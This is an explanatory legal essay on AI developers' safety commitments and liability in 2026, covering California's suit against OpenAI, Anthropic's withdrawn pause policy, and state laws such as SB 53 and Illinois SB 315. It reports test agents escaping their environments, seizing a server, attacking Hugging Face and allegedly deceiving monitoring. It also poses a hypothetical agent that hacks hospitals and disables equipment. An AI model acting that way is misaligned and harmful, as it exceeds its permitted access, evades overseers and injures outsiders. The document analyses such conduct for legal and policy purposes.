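The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, which President Trump and technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. Its voluntary standards include independent audits and protection against AI systems accessing computers without permission (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also lists internal monitoring and oversight by company boards. "Morally binding" is accurate, since no court can enforce the promise directly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

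On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines matter because a company without an outside auditor on January 1 will clearly have missed its commitment.

OpenAI has also made a binding safety commitment to California. In September 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (MLex, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then cleared the plan after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks'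 *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state could sue over the breach itself.

### How far companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies against the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

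These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret, perhaps for good reason, would score zero. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders cannot check many of the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

Companies had published twelve frameworks under the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Here too, the grades assess what companies wrote, so a low score doesn't show that a company failed to follow its framework.

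Individual cases are more useful to a plaintiff. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. They could disagree because the signatories had promised transparency without setting a deadline.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that was much easier to check. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received close to that much.

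### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Much of the case rests on what OpenAI had told people. Bonta says the company repeatedly assured its users and the public that it:

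- had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- monitored its models robustly
- tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out
- kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight

Bonta calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) names one of these policies, the Preparedness Framework, which allegedly required OpenAI to run a continuous and robust monitoring system.

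During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

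The public does not yet know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The term might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that took over a server. A company also has no general duty to announce every accident. Leaving out more than 50 incidents would be deceptive if OpenAI led people to think there were only 27, or if it kept praising its controls while it knew how often they failed.

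Bonta's account also conflicts with OpenAI's on how the company learned it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that one of its own alerts led its staff to the agents, and that it then told Hugging Face. Server logs and emails should show which account is right. The answer matters because the state's case is largely about whether the monitoring worked.

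OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. By early December, news outlets had reported no formal answer from OpenAI and no ruling.

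OpenAI is not the only developer facing such a claim. Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same consumer statute (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). OpenAI gains little by pointing to other developers' conduct in its defense.

### When is an assurance deceptive?

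Bonta's main claim, like LASST's, is under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). A statement is deceptive under the UCL if it is likely to mislead the public. When the state sues, it does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it, or that the company meant to deceive.

Companies usually answer that the statement was puffery, the legal term for a claim too vague to mislead anyone. *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997) concerned advertisements for a slow-growing lawn grass. A federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but held that "50% Less Mowing" was a factual claim that a rival could try to prove false.

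"Constant oversight" is easier to check than "appropriate safeguards", which is closer to a slogan, because a court can find out whether anyone was watching the agents on the night of July 11. But some of these phrases are Bonta's paraphrases, and OpenAI will insist on its exact words. The state would find it much harder to use "we aim to monitor our models closely" than "we monitor every test".

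OpenAI could also say that its commitments were sincere aspirations. California law treats a promise as fraud only if the person who made it never intended to keep it, so a company that sincerely promises in January to build a secure test environment does not commit fraud by failing to build it by July. This defense does not cover claims about the present. A company that writes "our test environments are secure" has to correct that statement when it learns otherwise, and OpenAI had evidence by early July that agents had reached the internet and seized an internal server. The state's best evidence would therefore be any present-tense assurance that OpenAI made or left online after that.

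Two California Supreme Court decisions help the state answer other likely defenses. Nike had responded to reports of abuse in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending its labor practices, and argued that these contributed to a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the court treated them as commercial speech, which states may punish if it is false or misleading. OpenAI's statements about safety also reach both voters and customers. A research paper would be harder to treat as advertising than a web page for prospective subscribers.

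Many ChatGPT users could care whether their monthly fee pays for experiments that break into other people's computers, though OpenAI might argue that they don't, since its tests of unreleased models do not change the product they get. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the court recognized a similar concern. It let people sue over locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, even though the locks worked, because some people care how and where a company makes its products.

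Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI uses the same method with weaker evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the complaint opens with a picture of a post in which OpenAI says it works with experts to update its systems and reduce risks, followed by the words "Not so." OpenAI may well have consulted experts and updated its systems, so Florida has to show that the post gave a false overall impression of safety, which is harder than disproving a fact.

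The money at stake depends on how a judge counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. The two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties if each of 80 losses of control were a violation, and $5 billion if each of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance counted as one. Judges have wide discretion over both the count and the amount per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and an appeals court upheld a total of about $302 million. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

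### Is OpenAI's testing a public nuisance?

Bonta's other claim, public nuisance, does not require a false statement. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory whose fumes drift over a town is one example. The state can ask a court to order whoever created the nuisance to remove it.

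In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint inside homes because they had promoted it for that use while knowing it poisoned children. A company's own statements can help prove such knowledge. Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it hard for the company to claim it did not foresee the danger.

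The difficulty is showing interference with a public right. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular companies, which can sue for themselves, and that it has since repaired its test environment. Bonta answers that any device connected to the internet could be next. The 80 incidents support that argument if many reached outsiders' systems, but much less if most stayed inside OpenAI. Courts elsewhere have also resisted expanding nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance to replace product liability.

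### Taking on a safety task and doing it badly

A private victim might rely on a different rule. In 1951 a tug ran aground off Louisiana because a Coast Guard lighthouse was dark. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but the Supreme Court held in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) that once it did, and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working.

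Section 324A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* states a general version. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person. If they do it carelessly, they are liable for the third person's physical harm, provided that at least one of these is also true:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
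- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim
- the harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on them

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot will alert parents if a child seems suicidal. A mother stops checking her son's phone because of this promise, the alert fails because nobody tested it, and he is badly hurt. She relied on the service, and her son is worse off than if the company had promised nothing. Plaintiffs have begun to use the rule. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking" alongside product liability and UCL claims.

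Developers will usually reply that they undertook nothing for the victim and that the victim did not rely on them. The reply would be strong if Hugging Face sued over the July attack. OpenAI was monitoring its agents for its own purposes, and Hugging Face probably did not protect its servers less because of the Preparedness Framework. Poor monitoring also did not make the attack more likely than no monitoring would have. Courts disagree about whether a promise alone can be an undertaking, and copied code may not count as physical harm.

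The rule fits contractors and auditors much better. If Irregular agreed to keep Anthropic's models off the internet during tests, it was providing Anthropic a service plainly necessary to protect strangers. Auditors hired under the White House Accord could be in the same position. An auditor that carelessly approved an insecure test environment might be liable to someone physically harmed by an agent that escaped, even though the accord creates no right to sue. But the auditor could cite *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), in which California's supreme court held that Dow Chemical's limited research on silicone for a breast implant maker did not make it responsible for the implants' safety. An auditor's liability would similarly depend on what it agreed to check.

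### A company's own rules as evidence of carelessness

In an ordinary negligence case, a broken safety commitment can matter even if nobody relied on it, because a company's own safety rules are some evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a driver died in a collision with a police car answering an emergency call. California's supreme court held that the jury should have been able to consider the police department's rules on emergency driving.

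Breaking an internal rule does not prove negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. If a developer's policy requires two people to watch every test and only one was watching, the jury still has to decide whether one was enough. The exact wording of the commitment also matters. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. If that version still applied in July and the test models had not reached that level, OpenAI could say it had followed the framework.

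Safety frameworks are more reliable as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. A company that lists autonomous hacking among the dangers it tracks, and designs tests for it, would struggle to convince a jury that no reasonable developer would have foreseen it.

Promises that many companies make can also help show what is normal in the industry, although the tugboat owners without radios followed normal practice and still lost their case. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave. OpenAI could argue from this that its monitoring was ordinary. But sixteen companies promised in Seoul to keep severe risks below set limits, and a plaintiff could argue that the industry's promises are a better guide to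 reasonable care than its usual practice. Pusateri's remark that every major lab has identified the problem could also help either side, because it suggests that the problem is common across the industry but also that the danger was foreseeable.

### Promises to investors

Investors can sue over safety claims too. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

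After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, including factual claims about its accident rate. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and it settled for $265 million. By contrast, in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders complained that the company had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. A federal appeals court dismissed that case because a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational". AI developers will compare their safety frameworks to Hewlett-Packard's code, but that comparison only works for statements of values, not for factual claims such as "we tested this model for hacking ability before release".

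An OpenAI investor could cite the gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80, but would have to show that executives knew the disclosure was misleading. Shares in a private company also have no public market price, so each investor would have to prove they relied on what OpenAI said.

Investors who buy shares under Anthropic's prospectus have less to prove, because a company is liable for an important false statement in the registration document for a share offering even if it honestly believed the statement. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk warnings give it a good deal of protection, but a warning can itself be misleading. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a shareholders' suit to proceed against Google's parent company, which had warned that privacy problems could hurt its business without disclosing that it had already found a serious one. Anthropic's models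 had already broken into four organizations' systems when it warned that AI systems "could" take harmful actions. But it had publicly announced the break-ins before the prospectus appeared, so investors would need to find something it had not disclosed.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

All of these claims concern a company that made a promise and did not keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic instead openly withdrew a promise.

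Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up with them, regardless of what other companies did. The February 2026 version removed this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, and issues regular risk reports. It says it would still delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

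Anthropic gave several reasons. Testing had turned out to be too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had not passed the rules the company had hoped for, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

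On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Their main complaint is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision. The statement is a judgment about the company's character. A court would probably find "safe AI company" too vague to prove true or false, whether Anthropic's critics or its marketing staff used the phrase.

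Whether Anthropic wronged anyone depends on who had a claim to the promise. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because they give people an assurance they want, and that only those people can release the person who made the promise. He also argues that someone who has led others to rely on a plan must take reasonable care that they aren't harmed by relying on it, for instance by warning them in time.

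An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a real grievance. A legislator who opposed a strict law on the grounds that careful companies were already restraining themselves may have one too. The public's case is less clear, because people who had never heard of the policy did not rely on it, even though it was supposed to protect them. Any complaint they have is about the danger itself and would apply equally to a company that had promised nothing.

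Anthropic's best defense is that it never promised to keep the policy unchanged. It had revised the policy before, and the 2024 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. It also announced and explained the change. But competition is a weak excuse for dropping a unilateral promise, because such a promise matters only when competitors refuse to make the same one, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. If a pause would have made the world more dangerous by leaving the lead to less careful companies, that could justify the change. It would also mean that the original promise was a mistake that harmed the people who relied on it.

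A lawsuit over the withdrawn pause commitment would probably fail. Courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract, but it is hard to reasonably rely on a policy staying the same when the company may revise it. The closest precedent is a privacy case involving Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company promised not to share its customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented the data out. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, objected in 2004 because the company had applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. A company could change its promise for new customers but not for existing ones. A pause commitment cannot be divided that way, because a dangerous model threatens both groups.

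### Does punishing broken promises discourage new ones?

If courts treat safety promises as evidence, company lawyers will advise against making them. Suppose a developer expects a detailed promise about monitoring to bring in $20 million of business, but sees a 10% chance of failing to keep it. If failing would cost $300 million, the expected cost is $30 million, so the developer will not make the promise. Outsiders then lose a standard they could have checked the developer against.

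Companies that fear their public commitments will be used against them may keep quiet about them, as may have happened with climate targets. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 large companies and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. Fear of greenwashing accusations is a plausible reason, though the survey did not prove it.

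The effect depends on what the law punishes. If a company is liable only for knowingly leaving up a statement that has become untrue, the developer in the example can avoid the $300 million by correcting its website. That rule alone would reward companies for not checking their statements, so the law also has to cover false statements that a company would have discovered with reasonable care, as California's separate false advertising statute does. A developer could then safely announce an ambitious goal, as long as it did not claim to have already achieved it.

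Publishing no safety framework does not protect a developer much either. The developer still has to take reasonable care, and a jury can compare it with rivals that have published frameworks. It may also lose business customers and staff who want to know how it tests its models.

Recent history also suggests that companies promise less mainly because of competition, not lawsuits. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to match a less careful rival, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment ten months later. By then, no court had held a developer liable for breaking a safety framework. Ignoring breaches in court would not have made these promises stronger.

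A company that fears lawsuits can write "we take safety seriously" and leave out anything a court could test. Privacy policies had the same problem after the FTC began enforcing them in the late 1990s, since a website with no policy had no promise to break. California responded with a law, in force from 2004, that required commercial websites collecting personal information from Californians to post a policy and follow it. The state has since passed a similar law requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

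## Laws that turn safety commitments into duties or into protection from lawsuits

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which companies had previously only promised to do. In 2026 Illinois legislators also considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from lawsuits over a catastrophe if they published such documents.

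### What the three state laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk
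- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

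The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic seems to have acted lawfully under this rule when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, because it announced and explained the change.

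The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite, based largely on SB 53, that dropped the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

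The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit. The auditor must see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish the report with limited redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and reviews its internal controls, but does not have to decide whether its models are safe.

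| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
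| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can a victim sue under it? | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and the leading developers earn far more. They might worry more about the publicity from a state lawsuit.

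The reporting rules also leave a gap. Under all three laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. Such deception is reportable without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the attack within days anyway but, according to the state, did not disclose most of its other losses of control in testing.

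In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### False statements and what victims can use

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

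Suppose a developer announces that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. Its executives believe this, but nobody has checked, and the testing team skipped the last two models. Nobody meant to deceive, so this is not fraud, but it could still violate SB 53 because it was unreasonable to make the claim without checking.

California could already sue over this sort of claim under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL). SB 53 raises the maximum penalty per violation from $2,500 to $1 million, although a court may count many more violations under the UCL. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a chatbot protects suicidal teenagers would fall outside it. Only large frontier developers face its penalties, though its prohibition covers all of them.

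Victims cannot collect these penalties, but none of the three laws changes their existing rights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that it does not stop a developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The word "factor" is broad enough that a developer might try to blame the AI itself, which AB 316 bars in California. But the clause only preserves existing defenses, and no established defense lets a company blame its software.

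SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a victim could argue that a developer that violated its framework should be presumed negligent. In California, a jury must presume negligence if the defendant violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

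The developer would reply that SB 53 is about transparency and does not define reasonable care. The legislature's findings partly support this reply, since they describe the law's purpose as creating more transparency and add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". No court appears to have decided the question. Even without the presumption, a jury could consider the developer's breach of its framework as evidence, as it could when frameworks were voluntary.

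### The fight over a liability shield in Illinois

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model's risks.

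A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

An exception to these conditions let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whether or not the agency approved them. The exception applied to the whole subsection that created the shield, so read literally, it might have protected even a reckless developer, although a court would probably have treated that as a drafting mistake.

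OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified for it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that might cause friction without improving safety much. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

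The concern about a patchwork is reasonable, but it does not justify a shield, because Illinois could accept the same documents as California without taking away anyone's right to sue. Illinois would also have gained little in return for the shield, since SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish similar documents.

Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That slightly overstates the bill's protection, because a developer would still have been liable for smaller harms and for recklessness. Law professors objected too. Anat Lior of Drexel University said it would be very hard to prove that a company had caused an AI disaster intentionally, and Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

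Anthropic preferred another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), which was considerably stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and required them to have a safety plan that would prevent such risks if they followed it. An auditor would have had to identify any part of the plan that was too vague to check, which would have discouraged companies from making vague promises.

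SB 3261 would have required companies that run large chatbots to publish child-safety plans. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $50,000 per violation from these companies, or $1 million from large frontier developers. The bill would not have given injured children a new right to damages, so it was more limited than Munis suggests in writing that it would have held developers liable for serious harm to children.

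The liability shield soon lost support. In mid-April, Cunningham told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include broad liability relief. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of Illinois residents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll may overstate the opposition. OpenAI later disavowed the shield. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

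On May 21, the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5. The next day, after three extended deadlines, it sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The House then passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none. Cunningham is among the bill's co-sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless legislators revive it before then.

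### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a small business asks an AI agent to collect unpaid invoices from a chain of hospitals. The agent breaks into the hospitals' network to look for payment records and disables medical equipment. As a result, 120 patients suffer serious injuries, with losses averaging $2 million per patient. The hospitals' equipment needs $60 million in repairs, and their suppliers lose $30 million in sales.

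The developer had tested the model properly before release. Its framework also required staff to review security alerts every day after release, but they carelessly missed two weeks of them. The developer then reported the accident to the state ten days late. The table assumes that the victims can prove negligence and that a jury puts all the fault on the developer.

| | Negligence law alone | With SB 53 | With SB 3444 |
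|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | $240 million | $240 million | $0 |
| Hospitals | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| Suppliers | Probably $0 | Probably $0 | $0 |
| State | $0 | Up to $2 million | $0 |

The suppliers probably recover nothing under any of the rules because their losses are purely financial. SB 53 does not change what the victims can recover, but negligence should be easier to prove because the missed reviews violate the developer's framework. The state could seek up to $1 million for the missed reviews and up to another $1 million for the late report.

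Under SB 3444, the victims would have to prove that the developer was reckless, for example by showing that managers knew about the alerts and chose to ignore them. The developer would keep the shield despite breaking its promise to review alerts, because the bill required it to follow its protocol only until release. The victims could still sue the small business, but it would have far less than $300 million.

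The shield also means that a developer can owe less for an accident above the threshold than for a smaller one below it. If the agent had injured 90 patients instead of 120, the accident would not have been a critical harm, and the developer would have owed $180 million to the patients and $60 million to the hospitals. Injuring another 30 people would therefore save the developer $240 million. No developer would injure people on purpose for this, but the rule would weaken developers' financial reasons to prevent the largest accidents. Those reasons are already too weak because no company could pay for such accidents in full.

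### Should following the rules protect a company?

SB 3444 was an extreme answer to the old question of how following safety rules should affect a company's liability when someone still gets hurt. A court could dismiss the lawsuit, treat the company's compliance as evidence of care, or give the compliance no weight.

**Dismissing the lawsuit** makes most sense when an expert regulator has examined the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device, and the Supreme Court held that this approval barred the patient's claims under state law. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such application. It considers all the patients a device might help, while a jury sees only the patient it hurt. If juries could overrule the FDA, manufacturers might withdraw devices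 that save more people than they harm.

But the same court had allowed a suit in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) over a pacemaker that had gone through a much quicker review, which took about 20 hours on average and focused mainly on whether the device was similar to an older one. Under SB 3444, no official would have had to review the developer's protocol. Even a careful regulator would know less about AI than about catheters. Weil told Politico that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but no comparable consensus exists for AI.

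**Treating compliance as evidence** is the usual approach in American courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Diana Levine, who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug went wrong. The FDA had approved the drug's label. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider the company's compliance with FDA rules, but that it did not prove the warning was adequate. The best argument for this approach is that manufacturers usually learn about new dangers before regulators do. An AI developer may discover a dangerous ability months before any legislature does. The disadvantage is that a developer can follow every rule and still not know whether a jury will find it liable.

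US law **ignores compliance** when deciding whether a company is liable for an oil spill. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the cleanup and certain damages even if it broke no rules. This gives companies a reason to look for precautions that regulators have not thought of. The act generally caps what a company owes, but it removes the cap if the company caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. A similar law for AI could reward developers for following safety rules while still giving victims some compensation.

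For now, treating compliance as evidence suits AI best. The three state laws require developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves and that no official has to approve. Following such a framework is good evidence of care if it is demanding, but proves very little if it is vague. Protection from lawsuits would make more sense if a competent regulator had tested the model and approved its safeguards, and then only for the dangers the regulator had examined.

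### What Congress might do

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under federal law, let injured people sue developers in federal court, and stop developers from using their terms of service to take that right away. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how its system works and the system's known limits, and it would lose the protection if it was reckless.

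The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444 because the patient could still sue a doctor, who normally has insurance. But a doctor may be unable to detect a flaw that the developer knew about and carelessly failed to disclose. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The Trump administration has concentrated on overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing most state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the president issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening states' federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade judges that each law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In March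 2026 the White House asked Congress to intervene, arguing that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted by PPC Land). In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were still regulating AI.

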